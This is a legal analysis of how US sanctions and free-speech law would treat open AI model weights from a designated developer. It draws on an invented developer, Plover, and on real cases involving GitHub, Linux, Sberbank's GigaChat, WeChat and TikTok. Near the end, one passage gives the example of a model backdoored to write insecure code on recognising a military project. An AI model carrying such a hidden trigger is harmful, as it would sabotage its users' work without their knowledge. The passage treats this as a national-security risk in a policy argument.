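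Foreigners face another risk, even if they have no American connection. OFAC may designate anyone who has "materially assisted" a blocked person or given it technological support. A host in Singapore that paid Moonshot royalties, or a programmer in Berlin who improved its training code, might be designated without having violated sanctions. If designated, they would lose access to American banks and suppliers, which would have to stop dealing with them.

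### OFAC's 2022 guidance on copying code

After OFAC designated Tornado Cash in August 2022, programmers did not know whether they could keep copies of its source code online. On 13 September, OFAC said US persons could copy the code and go on "making it available online for others to view", according to The Block's *Treasury says sanctions on Tornado Cash don't stop people from sharing code*. They could also discuss the code, teach it and print it in textbooks. OFAC qualified this guidance with "absent additional facts" but did not specify which facts would change the answer.

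OFAC let people interact with Tornado Cash's code as long as they did not engage in a prohibited transaction with Tornado Cash, according to the National Law Review. Sending money through its pools remained illegal, even for someone who reached them through an archived copy of the deleted website.

A mirror of K3 fits this guidance well if the mirror's owner has no connection with Moonshot. Running K3 fits less clearly, because the phrase "for others to view" suits source code, which programmers read, better than weights, which people download to run. But OFAC objected to the use of particular pools that it considered Tornado Cash's property, while an American running K3 at home uses none of Moonshot's equipment. The guidance therefore gives that American some support, but only by inference.

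OFAC's answer about copying code, FAQ 1076, was also written about Tornado Cash, which OFAC removed from its sanctions list in March 2025. A week later, *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025) reported that OFAC had recently taken down a companion answer, FAQ 1095, which had described Tornado Cash as an organisation, but did not mention FAQ 1076. In November 2024, after the Fifth Circuit's ruling, an editor had added a note to a copy of *OFAC FAQ 1076* predicting that OFAC would remove or amend it. It is unclear whether OFAC has formally done so. A host of K3 could cite the answer as evidence of how OFAC once understood its own rules, but would be unwise to treat it as permission.

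### Eight acts after an invented designation

In this invented example, OFAC designates Plover, an AI developer in Shenzhen, on 1 March under rules like those for cyber sanctions, and issues no general licence. Plover has already published two models on its page at an American model library. Plover 1 is under the MIT licence. Plover 2's licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement and pay Plover a tenth of what they earn from the model. Plover also sells access to both models through its own API. All eight acts in the table take place after 1 March. The last column gives an estimate of how confident a careful lawyer could be that each act is lawful.

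| Act | Rule that would apply | Main defence | Confidence that it is lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US user downloads Plover 1 from Plover's page | Ban on receiving goods or services from a blocked person | A finished, published file is exempt information | Moderate |
| A US platform keeps Plover's page running | Ban on services to a blocked person | Banning the hosting would regulate information indirectly | Low |
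| A third party's mirror of Plover 1 stays up | Ban on services for a blocked person's benefit | The owner acts independently, and the file is exempt information | Fairly high |
| A US cloud company sells use of Plover 1 and pays Plover nothing | Bans on dealing in blocked property and on services for Plover's benefit | The company serves only its customers, and Plover has no stake in the copy | Moderate |
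| A US cloud company sells use of Plover 2 and owes Plover a fee | Bans on payments and on dealing in blocked contracts | Fees for a finished work may be exempt | Very low |
| A US firm publishes a derivative of Plover 1 | Ban on services for Plover's benefit or involving its property | The firm works for itself and publishes its own file | Moderate to fairly high |
| A US engineer sends Plover bug fixes | Ban on services to a blocked person | The message transfers nothing of value, or the fix is already public | Low |
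| A US firm buys access to Plover's API | Bans on payments and on receiving services | None likely to succeed | Almost none |

#### Downloading, hosting and mirroring

Someone who downloads Plover 1 from Plover's page receives it from a blocked person, even though the file is free. The best defence is the exemption for information, since the file is already finished and Plover does nothing more for the user. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and an expert on export and transaction controls, has suggested that downloads of open models might be exempt on this ground. He thinks it unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit them, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*.

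The user could reduce the risk by getting the same file from a mirror. Comparing checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents, would confirm that the two files are identical. A user who downloaded Plover 1 in February would be even safer, because that user would have received nothing from Plover since the designation.

The designation might also make the model's licence ineffective for later users. OFAC's rules void any transfer of rights in blocked property that takes place after the designation without a licence from OFAC. If Plover owns a copyright in Plover 1, someone who downloads the model in June may therefore get the file without valid permission to use it. The problem arises only if copyright covers weights.

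The platform's legal risk comes from Plover's account. The platform stores Plover's files, displays its documentation, accepts its new versions and tells it how many people have downloaded them. OFAC could call each of these a service to Plover. The platform could rely on the TikTok rulings against regulating information indirectly, and that argument might win in court for files Plover has already published. But few lawyers would advise the platform to carry on as before and wait for a lawsuit, especially after the Apple settlement. They would probably advise it to lock Plover out of the account. The platform could then consider offering the published files from its own page, which would be more like a mirror.

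Someone who runs a mirror is in a much better position because Plover neither asked for the copy nor gets any service from them. Mirroring is also the act that OFAC's 2022 guidance comes closest to permitting. The "additional facts" that would change the answer probably include a request from Plover, or a new company that Plover's friends set up on 2 March to distribute its next release. The rules forbid transactions that evade the ban.

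The Apple case involved something similar. SIS transferred some of its apps to a company formed days after SIS was designated, and later transferred the rest to another company. OFAC treated the apps as still blocked and counted Apple's role in the transfers against it. An independent mirror is different because Plover transfers no ownership and earns nothing from the copy.

#### Selling use of the model

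The cloud company that sells Plover 1 does its work for its own customers. According to Interconnected, providers of Kimi models could operate this way before K3, downloading the files, running them and selling the output without any explicit deal with Moonshot. To prohibit the cloud company's work, OFAC would have to argue that the company performs a service "with respect to" Plover's property interests. It would first have to show that Plover still had an interest in the copy, and the MIT licence leaves Plover very little.

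The exemption for information helps this company less than it helps the downloader, because the company sells the use of the model and not the file. The company should also avoid taking technical advice from Plover or marketing jointly with it. Using Plover's logo would be risky too, since OFAC's list of property includes trademarks, but the company could presumably tell customers which model it runs.

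If the company sells Plover 2 instead, it has a contract with a blocked person. Suppose it took in 3 million dollars in February and owes Plover a tenth of that. From 1 March it must put the 300,000 dollars into a blocked, interest-bearing account in the United States. This takes care of the existing debt, but the company can't keep selling Plover 2 and paying each month's fee into the same account, because every new sale carries out the contract, and the prohibitions apply even to contracts signed before the designation.

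The company might cite *Kalantari*, the ruling on rights to finished Iranian films. But Plover would earn a continuing share of new sales, and it probably also gives the company technical help, which would not be exempt. Interconnected calls such a contract "clearly an instance of doing business". It also calls K3's $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. If OFAC designated Moonshot, most big American hosts of K3 would therefore be in the same position as the company selling Plover 2.

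#### Improving the model

A firm that fine-tunes Plover 1 on tax law and publishes the result under its own name is working for itself. Plover can download the improved version and learn from it, but so can everyone else, and the closest OFAC comes to defining benefit does not obviously cover help that a firm offers to everyone. The firm's defence would be much weaker if Plover had commissioned the work or received part of the income. It would also be weaker if the firm uploaded the new version to Plover's own page.

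According to the licence clause that Willison quotes, the separate agreement that large hosts must sign also covers K3's "derivative works". A large host therefore could not avoid the agreement, or the sanctions problem that comes with it, by slightly altering the weights.

Sending bug fixes to Plover is riskier than publishing a derivative, even though the engineer may do far less work. The engineer is helping a blocked company directly, and it doesn't matter that the help is free. The exemption for personal communications might protect an email telling Plover that its model crashes on long documents, but a working patch has value because it saves Plover the cost of an engineer.

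Open-source projects face a related problem when a sanctioned party offers them code. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects, published advice on this in January 2025. According to a summary in ADMIN's *How Global Regulations and Sanctions Affect Open Source* (2025), projects can usually review an unsolicited patch from someone in a sanctioned region, but helping the contributor to diagnose the problem or improve the code would probably not be allowed. Projects should also avoid contributor licence agreements, which settle rights in donated code, with anyone on the sanctions list.

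The advice allows accepting a patch from a sanctioned contributor but treats helping such a person as a likely violation, and the engineer is offering help. It would be safer for the engineer to publish the fix for all users of Plover 1 and not discuss it with Plover. Plover could still copy the fix, but it would be using published information that the engineer had not prepared at its request. The Linux Foundation's *OFAC Sanctions and Open Source Collaboration* expresses the hope that the authorities will eventually clarify that open-source work may continue "unabated".

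#### Buying the developer's own service

An American firm that buys access to Plover's API pays a blocked person and receives a service from it. The exemption for information won't protect this purchase, just as it wouldn't protect buying access to Moonshot's API. The firm would still be dealing with Plover if it bought through a middleman in Singapore who forwards the requests, because Plover would still perform the service.

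A marketplace such as OpenRouter would have to remove Plover from its list of providers. It could instead send American customers to an independent host of Plover 1 that OFAC had not designated, though independent hosting carries a moderate legal risk.

### How a general licence could settle the doubtful cases

A large cloud company will not rely on a moderate chance of being right, because it can make more money by selling another model than by defending this one. OFAC could remove much of the doubt by issuing a general licence on the day of the designation. For Plover, the licence might let US persons download, copy, store, run and alter any weights published before 1 March, and sell the use of them, as long as they paid Plover nothing and gave it no help. It might also give companies with fee agreements 60 days to end them. The licence could authorise these acts only "to the extent" that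 the rules prohibit them, so OFAC would not have to decide whether weights are property or information.

If OFAC licensed downloads of Plover 1, it would have to draft the licence carefully. Under the cyber rules in the Federal Register, a licence also covers the ordinary steps needed to carry out a permitted act, but not a step that involves the blocked person unless its terms explicitly include that step. Permission to download Plover 1 would therefore protect the independent owner of a mirror but might not protect the platform running Plover's page. If OFAC had designated Plover under two sanctions programmes, the licence would have to refer to both. The licence would not excuse earlier conduct unless its terms covered it, and it would not replace any permission the Commerce Department required.

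If OFAC withdrew the licence, someone who had downloaded Plover 1 under it could argue that their copy was permanently free of restrictions. Under the rules, property that a blocked person transfers in a licensed transaction stops being blocked, unless another blocked interest in it remains. The argument would be weaker for Plover 2, because Plover keeps a right to fees from large hosts. OFAC can also exclude a particular person, company or type of transaction from any general licence, so even a large host that had followed the terms could lose its permission.

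OFAC could instead publish guidance, as it did for Tornado Cash. This would be quicker, but OFAC would only be explaining how it interprets a prohibition, not authorising anything that is prohibited. It could also consider applications for specific licences one at a time. In 2022 it promised a "favorable licensing policy" to people whose cryptocurrency was stuck in Tornado Cash's pools, according to The Block. That was workable for people trying to recover money, but it would be very slow for thousands of companies that wanted to keep using a model.

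The most important term might be the cut-off date. If the licence covered only weights published before 1 March, businesses could keep their existing systems but would be unsure whether they could use Plover 3, released in June. A government that wanted to reduce Americans' dependence on Plover might choose that date for this reason. Anyone who downloaded Plover 3 would have to rely on the exemption for information, and large hosts would probably not offer it until OFAC or a court had said whether the exemption applied.

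## How platforms have treated code and weights from sanctioned developers

Plover is invented, but American platforms have already had to decide what to do with code from people and companies under US sanctions. Hugging Face, for example, hosts open weights from a Russian bank that OFAC blocked in 2022. The platforms' conduct gives some idea of how an American host would treat K3 after a designation. It does not settle what the law requires, because a platform may be too strict for fear of a penalty or too lax because nobody has complained.

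### GitHub and the embargoed territories

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects in repositories that their owners can make public or keep private. In July 2019, some developers in Iran and Crimea complained that GitHub had blocked their accounts. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, confirmed in posts carried by GeekWire that it had restricted private repositories and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. Public repositories stayed open to developers everywhere, and Friedman said the company had tried to do no more than the law required.

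GitHub was responding to embargoes on whole territories, such as Iran, not to designations of particular people. It treated published and unpublished code very differently. According to GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019), users could regain access to a restricted private repository by making it public. Users who kept their repositories private could neither download nor delete the contents, because GitHub did not think the law let it allow either.

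GitHub's practice offers some support for hosting open weights, but its trade-controls policy justifies the practice narrowly, on the grounds that public repositories support "personal communications". Restricted users may make their private repositories public only for that purpose, not for commercial use. This reasoning is closer to the sanctions exemption for personal messages than to the Berman Amendment. A student's hobby project might qualify as a personal communication, but Moonshot's release of K3, a 1.56-terabyte commercial model, hardly could. A platform would need a different legal argument for hosting K3.

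On 5 January 2021, about seventeen months after Friedman's posts, GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* that it had obtained a US licence to offer all its services in Iran, private and public, free and paid. According to a separate company post, GitHub later restored private and paid features in Syria after the United States relaxed its sanctions and export controls there.

The Iranian licence does not cover anyone on OFAC's list. If GitHub determines that a user is listed, its policy is to flag the account and remove access to every feature, wherever the user lives. The policy also bars other people from using the site on a listed user's behalf. These rules would apply to Moonshot if OFAC designated it. The policy is less clear about what happens to public files that a listed user has already uploaded, a question that came up twice in 2022.

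### Sberbank's programmers and the Tornado Cash code

On 6 April 2022 OFAC blocked Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The Treasury's announcement, *U.S. Treasury Escalates Sanctions on Russia for Its Atrocities in Ukraine* (2022), also named 42 subsidiaries, several of them software or computing companies. OFAC gave Americans until just after midnight on 13 April to wind down their dealings with the bank (DLA Piper, 2022).

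GitHub suspended the accounts of some Russian developers that month because of their links to sanctioned organisations. Squires (2022), who had recently become a lead maintainer of Quick and Nimble, two projects popular with Apple developers, found that some contributors' bug reports, comments and proposed changes had disappeared, including the discussion of a critical bug fix. The code that the projects had already accepted from them remained.

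GitHub restored the missing material by 21 April. One of its directors told Squires that its only tool for suspending accounts had been built for spammers, whose activity usually needed to be erased. The deletions are therefore not evidence of what GitHub's lawyers thought about published work, but they suggest that a sudden designation could accidentally damage other people's projects. If a model library closed Moonshot's account with a similar tool, every program that fetched K3 from that page would lose access to it there, whether or not the law required the files to be removed.

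Sberbank's own code seems to have stayed on GitHub. Its AI laboratory had published LightAutoML, a tool that builds machine-learning models automatically. In Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the page *sberbank-ai-lab/LightAutoML* dates the last change to 14 April 2022 and marks the repository as archived, so people can read it but not change it. A second page, *sb-ai-lab/LightAutoML*, shows a repository for the same tool, created under a new account on 18 April, with a homepage on Sber's developer site. The most likely explanation is that the laboratory moved its work there within days, though the index does not identify who moved it.

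The new repository was still receiving changes in November 2024. If Sberbank, or staff acting for it, ran the account, GitHub's policy should have excluded them. GitHub may have missed the connection, as Apple did with SIS, or may have had a legal reason to allow the account. Keeping the frozen copy online is easier to defend, because it left old public code available without helping anyone develop it.

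GitHub was much stricter with Tornado Cash. It took down the project's open-source repositories after OFAC designated Tornado Cash in August 2022. When OFAC later issued guidance that Americans could share the code, GitHub restored the repositories in read-only mode, as The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode* reported. GitHub had removed more than OFAC thought necessary. A cautious host could well do the same with K3's weights, leaving users without them until OFAC explained its position.

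### The removal of the Linux maintainers

Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, depends on volunteers and company engineers around the world who propose changes to its code. The maintainer of each part of the software decides which changes to accept. On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed about a dozen people with apparent Russian links from the official list of maintainers. His only explanation was "various compliance requirements", and he said they could return if they provided enough documentation, according to Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds affirms expulsion of Russian maintainers* (2024).

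Serge Semin, one of those removed, complained publicly that nobody would tell him which requirements had applied. Another Linux developer, James Bottomley, apologised to him on 24 October and summarised the legal advice. Bottomley (2024) wrote in *Re: linux: Goodbye from a Linux community volunteer* that people could not be maintainers if their employer was on OFAC's list, or if a listed company owned or controlled it. Semin's employer was on the list. Bottomley said in a follow-up message that he was writing in "no official capacity", but was expressing the views of several people he had consulted.

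Bottomley also hoped the removals would satisfy the Treasury, so that Linux would not have to remove existing patches. He did not argue that those patches were safe. The project's first response was to stop working with the developers but keep their existing code. Removing the code would have been far more disruptive, since later code may depend on a patch from years before. American companies that have built products on Kimi would face a similar problem if they had to remove it.

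Rick Sanders of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, thought the removals were defensible but unnecessary. Many people had blamed Executive Order 14071, which bars Americans from providing certain software services to Russia. Sanders (2024), in *Linux banned Russian contributors*, replied that the Russian maintainers were instead giving their work to a project based in America. Sanders concluded that none of the Russia sanctions stops Russians from contributing to American projects under the GPL, the licence that Linux uses.

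The point about the executive order is sound, but the conclusion is too broad for people who work for listed companies. The Treasury's announcement about Sberbank, for example, expressly forbids Americans to provide services to the bank or receive them from it. Sanders also accepts that a contributor to GPL software enters into a contract with those who distribute it. If the contributor were acting for a blocked company, that contract could itself be a problem. The maintainers' best reply would be that OFAC had listed their employers but not them, so any work they did for Linux in their own time was their own. That reply would depend on each person's job, which may be why Kroah-Hartman asked for documents.

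### One-way publication and two-way collaboration

The Linux Foundation tried to turn this experience into general advice in *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (29 January 2025). It acknowledged that OFAC had issued no clear guidance on open source and that its own advice relied on interpretation. Its advice on accepting code rests on the exemption for informational materials. The Foundation argued that OFAC appears generally to treat open-source code as informational, so an American project that only receives existing code from a listed company should be exempt.

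The exemption would no longer apply if the project asked the company's engineer to write or change something. If the engineer sends a patch without being asked, the maintainers may rewrite it and add it to their software while the engineer watches, but discussing improvements with the engineer could amount to a service to the listed company. The Foundation wants to prevent that exchange, even if the resulting code would be identical.

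In another of the Foundation's examples, a listed chipmaker submits a driver, code that makes its processor work with an open-source program. The Foundation thinks the contribution would probably still be an issue, even though the code is finished and nobody asked for it, because it directly benefits the chipmaker's product. It says much the same about a driver that the chipmaker pays someone in an unsanctioned country to submit.

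This example is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's view of the exemption. If finished code is exempt information, its usefulness to the sender should not remove the exemption. The Foundation may be assuming that a project that adopts the driver will also maintain it, and so work for the chipmaker. The example matters for AI because new models often need changes to the programs that run them. If OFAC designated Moonshot and Moonshot offered an American project a patch that made its program run K4, the project would be in much the same position as the one offered the driver. It would be safer for the project to write its own support for K4 after the model came out, for its own users and without consulting Moonshot.

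Under the Foundation's advice, an American who downloads K3 is in a safer position because they receive a finished file and send nothing back to Moonshot. But the advice was written about source code, which people can read, and the argument that weights are information is weaker. The advice also mainly covers what an open-source project may receive. Hugging Face provides services to Moonshot, so it could not rely on the rule about one-way receipt to keep Moonshot's account active. It might instead do what GitHub did with Tornado Cash, and keep the files available while preventing further work on them.

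### A blocked bank's weights on Hugging Face

In November 2025 Sberbank, which now trades as Sber, published the weights of several of its AI models, including the language model GigaChat, under the MIT licence (Business Report, 2025). Andrey Belevtsev, the bank's head of technology, said its strategy was "to become an open foundation for innovation nationwide". A 702-billion-parameter preview of GigaChat 3 appeared on Hugging Face that month (ai-sage, *GigaChat3*, 2025).

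According to *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI* (Mitchell, 2026), Sber released the model on 7 July 2026. ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5* collection on Hugging Face contains a 432-billion-parameter model whose main files are dated the same day. The collection page does not name Sber, but the model's name and date leave little doubt that it came from Sber. The files were still there in late August 2026, more than four years after OFAC blocked the bank.

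This is the closest real case to Plover's page, if Sberbank was still on OFAC's list when the weights appeared. An American platform hosted a blocked developer's files on what seems to be the developer's own account, and it did more than store them. The page for a smaller speech model, ai-sage's *GigaChat3.1-Audio-10B-A1.8B*, includes instructions for running it with several programs and shows 174,062 downloads in one month. A government lawyer could also use Belevtsev's remark to argue that the hosting benefits Sber by helping it carry out its business strategy.

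Sberbank is a better test than a Chinese developer that is only on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Linux Foundation points out that a company on that list faces no OFAC restrictions unless OFAC lists it too. A platform could therefore host an Entity List company's weights without having to consider whether it was serving a blocked person.

The GigaChat pages show that a developer's weights can stay on the main American model library after the developer is designated, but this does not establish that the hosting is lawful. Hugging Face could be relying on the exemption for information, have a specific licence, or have failed to connect the name "ai-sage" with the bank. The public may learn of a specific licence only if its holder announces it, as GitHub did with Iran.

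OFAC's position is just as hard to infer from the pages staying up. It may regard the weights as exempt, have other priorities, or not have noticed them. The government also has ten years to bring a case, so Hugging Face isn't safe just because time has passed. Apple, for example, settled more than four years after OFAC designated SIS.

Moonshot would probably attract closer attention than Sberbank in any case. OFAC listed Sberbank because it operated in Russia's financial sector, and the Treasury wanted to make the war in Ukraine harder to fund. GigaChat had little to do with either. American demand for the flagship also seems small, since the five versions of GigaChat 3.5 together showed only about 2,000 downloads a month from all countries. If the Treasury designated Moonshot over how it built K3, officials and competing American companies would be watching the model from the first day,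 and Hugging Face could not expect them to overlook Moonshot's page.

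## What the First Amendment would allow

Because the Berman Amendment is an ordinary statute, Congress can narrow it or pass a separate law that it doesn't affect. A court might also decide that it never covered weights. Even then, Americans who use K3 could argue that a restriction violates the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". In remarks that CNAS published, John Costello called the Berman Amendment a proxy for the First Amendment and said that even if the government sidesteps the statute, "greater legal questions remain".

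The government can restrict speech if its reason is good enough. If a rule targets speech for its content, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. If the rule's purpose is unrelated to content, they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government usually loses under strict scrutiny and often wins under intermediate scrutiny, so a case about K3 would depend heavily on why officials restricted it.

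### Americans' right to receive foreign material

Moonshot probably could not bring the case itself. The husband and daughter of Francesca Albanese, an Italian who reports to the United Nations on the Palestinian territories, challenged US sanctions on her in *Cali v. Trump* (2026). In June the D.C. Circuit let most of the sanctions take effect while the government appeals. Two of the three judges wrote that the First Amendment does not protect what foreigners say abroad, quoting a 2025 Supreme Court statement that "foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights". They added that foreigners can invoke the Fifth Amendment to protect property in the United States. Moonshot might therefore contest the freezing of an American bank account, but not on free-speech grounds.

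An American who wants the file has a separate right to receive it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American pamphlet publisher, had sued after the Post Office detained his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Court reasoned that people would hesitate to ask officials for such material. It didn't matter that the magazine came from the Chinese government, because the right belonged to the American addressee. If OFAC required Americans to apply for a licence before downloading K3, they could compare the application to the card in *Lamont*.

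The Treasury could answer *Lamont* with *Teague v. Regional Commissioner of Customs* (1968), in which the federal appeals court in New York upheld sanctions rules that required Americans to have a licence to receive publications from China and North Vietnam. The rules were meant to keep dollars from those countries, and the court considered their effect on speech "only incidental". In *Rona v. Trump*, Judge Jesse Furman (2025) described those rules as a content-neutral currency embargo. That reasoning would support a ban on paying Moonshot for its API, but it gives much weaker support to a ban on free downloads, which involve no payment.

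### Encryption programs, DVDs and printed guns

*Lamont* helps only if K3's weights are enough like a magazine. The closest cases concern computer code. They began with Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department treated encryption as a military item and refused him permission to publish the program and his paper about it.

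In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly declined to rule on object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs, as Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of AI regulation, say instead that the panel denied protection to object code. The panel's opinion has no legal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the dispute, which ended before the rehearing.

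Other appeals courts adopted much of its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. The Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that the court's test for what counts as speech has no limit. Under that test, he argued, a padlock would be speech, because handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works.

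*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is less encouraging for anyone who hosts K3. A hacker magazine posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The appeals court in New York accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it or knowingly linking to it, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could therefore treat weights as speech and still allow the government to keep them off American sites.

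The most recent appellate ruling concerns Defense Distributed, a company that wants to publish files for 3D-printed guns. In February 2026, the appeals court in Philadelphia confirmed that code can be protected speech but held that the company had not given enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). People challenging a ban on K3 would thus need evidence about what others do with the weights, because arguing that code is speech would not be enough.

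### Whether weights are speech

Most recent writing specifically on weights argues that they are not protected speech. Rozenshtein argues this because people don't use weights to communicate. An engineer can read the source code of a small model in a few minutes but can learn almost nothing from its weights without running the model or analysing the weights with other software. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code because both instruct a machine. They think the algorithms used in training are probably protected, since engineers write and discuss those. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, reach the same conclusion about weights and would treat sharing them as conduct.

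A defender of weights could reply that the First Amendment protects information as well as conversation. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated pharmacy records about doctors' prescriptions as speech, although nobody had written them to express an idea. An article on Lawfare classifies weights as the data on which a model's inferences are based. Researchers' study of weights would also be useful evidence after the gun-file ruling. Rozenshtein rejects the comparison with scientific data because people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and rarely as a description of the world. He is surely right about the main use of K3's weights.

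The developer's choices may also count as expression. Moonshot decided what K3 would refuse to discuss and which answers to reward, somewhat as an editor decides what a newspaper prints. But those are a foreign company's choices, so an American could rely on them only as a recipient. The argument is stronger for an American who publishes a derivative model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. The name alone carries a political message. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment applies when distributing weights conveys this kind of message, though he thinks the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message.

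The best argument may be one that doesn't require weights to be speech. Newsprint and ink are not speech, but in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on them because it fell on the press. People use language models to write and to find things out, so a ban on a model burdens what they write and read. Rozenshtein himself notes that the government could not ban a video game even if the object code on the disk is unprotected. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), a think tank's submission to the Commerce Department, likewise argued that the First Amendment limits restrictions on both publishing open models and using them.

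This argument depends on whether a model's output is speech. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that much of it is. He notes that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to decide, and that the case then settled. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, but not to protect the model itself as a speaker. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #5* on the blog thezvi, wants advocates to find test cases on the creation, distribution and use of advanced AI. He thinks it should matter a lot that these are large *language* models.

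Rozenshtein answers that most people use AI through the cloud and don't need the weights. That answer is weaker if the sanction also stops American clouds from running K3. The government would then argue that K3's users can switch to an American model, and most of them could. The strongest claim would belong to people for whom no other model works, such as security researchers whose requests the commercial models refuse.

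Even if the First Amendment protects publishing weights, courts might allow some advance control. They are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it is published, but Mark and Scher argue that a system for approving model releases could still be lawful if it gave developers enough procedural safeguards. OFAC's licensing would be a poor fit because OFAC has no deadline for deciding applications. The problem would be most serious for a future model such as K4, because Americans would need permission to republish it from the day of its release.

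### WeChat and the users who had no substitute

In August 2020, President Trump issued an order against WeChat, a Chinese app for messages, calls and payments, on the same day as his order against TikTok. The Commerce Department then prohibited Americans from distributing the app or hosting it. A group of American WeChat users sued. In *US WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco blocked the prohibitions on 19 September, the day before they were due to take effect.

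Unlike the judges in the TikTok cases that year, who relied on the Berman Amendment, Beeler relied on the First Amendment. Many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for WeChat, because their relatives in China could not use the American apps. She found serious questions about whether the prohibitions were a prior restraint on their communication, and thought the prohibitions probably failed intermediate scrutiny too. The government had shown that China posed a general threat, but offered "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address it. It could have taken narrower steps, such as removing the app from government devices.

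The point about evidence could help K3's users, since the government has published none for its accusation against Moonshot. They would have more trouble showing that they had no alternative. WeChat was valuable because of the people on it, whereas a program that calls K3 can usually be adjusted to call another model. Beeler's ruling was also preliminary, and President Biden withdrew the order before any higher court had ruled on her reasoning.

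### The 2024 act and *TikTok v. Garland*

In April 2024, Congress instead passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The act does not depend on IEEPA, so the Berman Amendment does not limit it. It names TikTok and its Chinese parent company ByteDance, and lets the President add other apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. An app could avoid the prohibition if its owner sold it to a buyer outside those countries' control.

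The act bars app stores from distributing or updating a covered app, and bars hosting companies from providing services that enable others to do so. Users face no liability. The penalty is up to 5,000 dollars for each American user who gets or updates the app through the company. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was 850 billion dollars. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores in January 2025 and restored it in February, after the Attorney General assured them they would not be penalised. A similar law for weights would not need to reach the university's copy of K3, because few hosts would risk such a penalty.

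On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the act as applied to TikTok, without dissent, in *TikTok v. Garland*. The Court assumed that the act burdened speech, and it applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's main reason was unrelated to what people said on TikTok. The app collected users' locations, contacts and private messages, and Chinese law could oblige ByteDance to give them to the Chinese government. The justices accepted that preventing this was an important interest. They found that requiring a sale was a reasonable way to protect it and deferred to Congress's judgement that lesser measures would not work.

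The government had also argued that China might secretly change what TikTok showed people. The Court did not rely on that argument, and Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that it was right not to. The Court stressed that its decision was narrow. It said that TikTok's size, its exposure to Chinese control and the data it gathered justified special treatment, and that a law aimed at any other speaker "would by necessity entail a distinct inquiry".

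### A file that sends nothing back

As written, the 2024 act would not cover K3. It applies to websites and applications, and it covers a company other than ByteDance only if that company runs a service that has over a million monthly users and lets them share content with each other. Moonshot's chat app might conceivably meet that definition. A weight file on Hugging Face is neither a website nor an application, and Moonshot doesn't run the American companies that host it. Congress would have to write a new provision for models, and the government would have to defend it with reasons that apply to a weight file.

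The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law as a way to keep China from collecting Americans' personal data, and that reason does not apply to published weights. An American who runs Moonshot's K3 on their own machine sends Moonshot no location, contacts or messages. If an American cloud company runs the model, the customers' data goes to that company. The Court's reasoning would therefore support a ban on Moonshot's own API, which sends every question to a Chinese company, but not a ban on the weights.

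Corporate control is also a weak reason for banning a downloaded copy, because Moonshot cannot change a file on someone else's disk the way ByteDance could change TikTok for all its users overnight. The 2024 act let TikTok continue if ByteDance gave up control, which Moonshot already does with each copy an American downloads. Moonshot still controls its next release, but Americans can inspect that release before deciding whether to install it.

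The government could instead justify a ban by the risk of hidden backdoors. A model trained to write insecure code when it recognises a military project would be dangerous even if it never contacted Beijing. Preventing that is plainly an important interest, and because it is unrelated to any message, intermediate scrutiny would apply. The dispute would be over how much the ban covers. The government could keep Chinese models out of military and other sensitive systems, or require tests before companies use them there. If it also banned hobbyists from using K3 to write poems, it would have to explain why those narrower measures were not enough. *TikTok* suggests that judges would accept a careful explanation from Congress. They might be less willing to accept one from the Treasury that rested only on a short memorandum and secret evidence.

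Theft is the reason officials stressed most in July 2026. Punishing Moonshot for it would have nothing to do with speech. Applying the punishment to an American who merely copied the file is harder to justify. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he had played no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. The owner of a K3 mirror had no part in any distillation either. But the Court was protecting news about a public dispute, and it might not do the same for a commercial product. The government would also argue that removing the American market would deter future theft.

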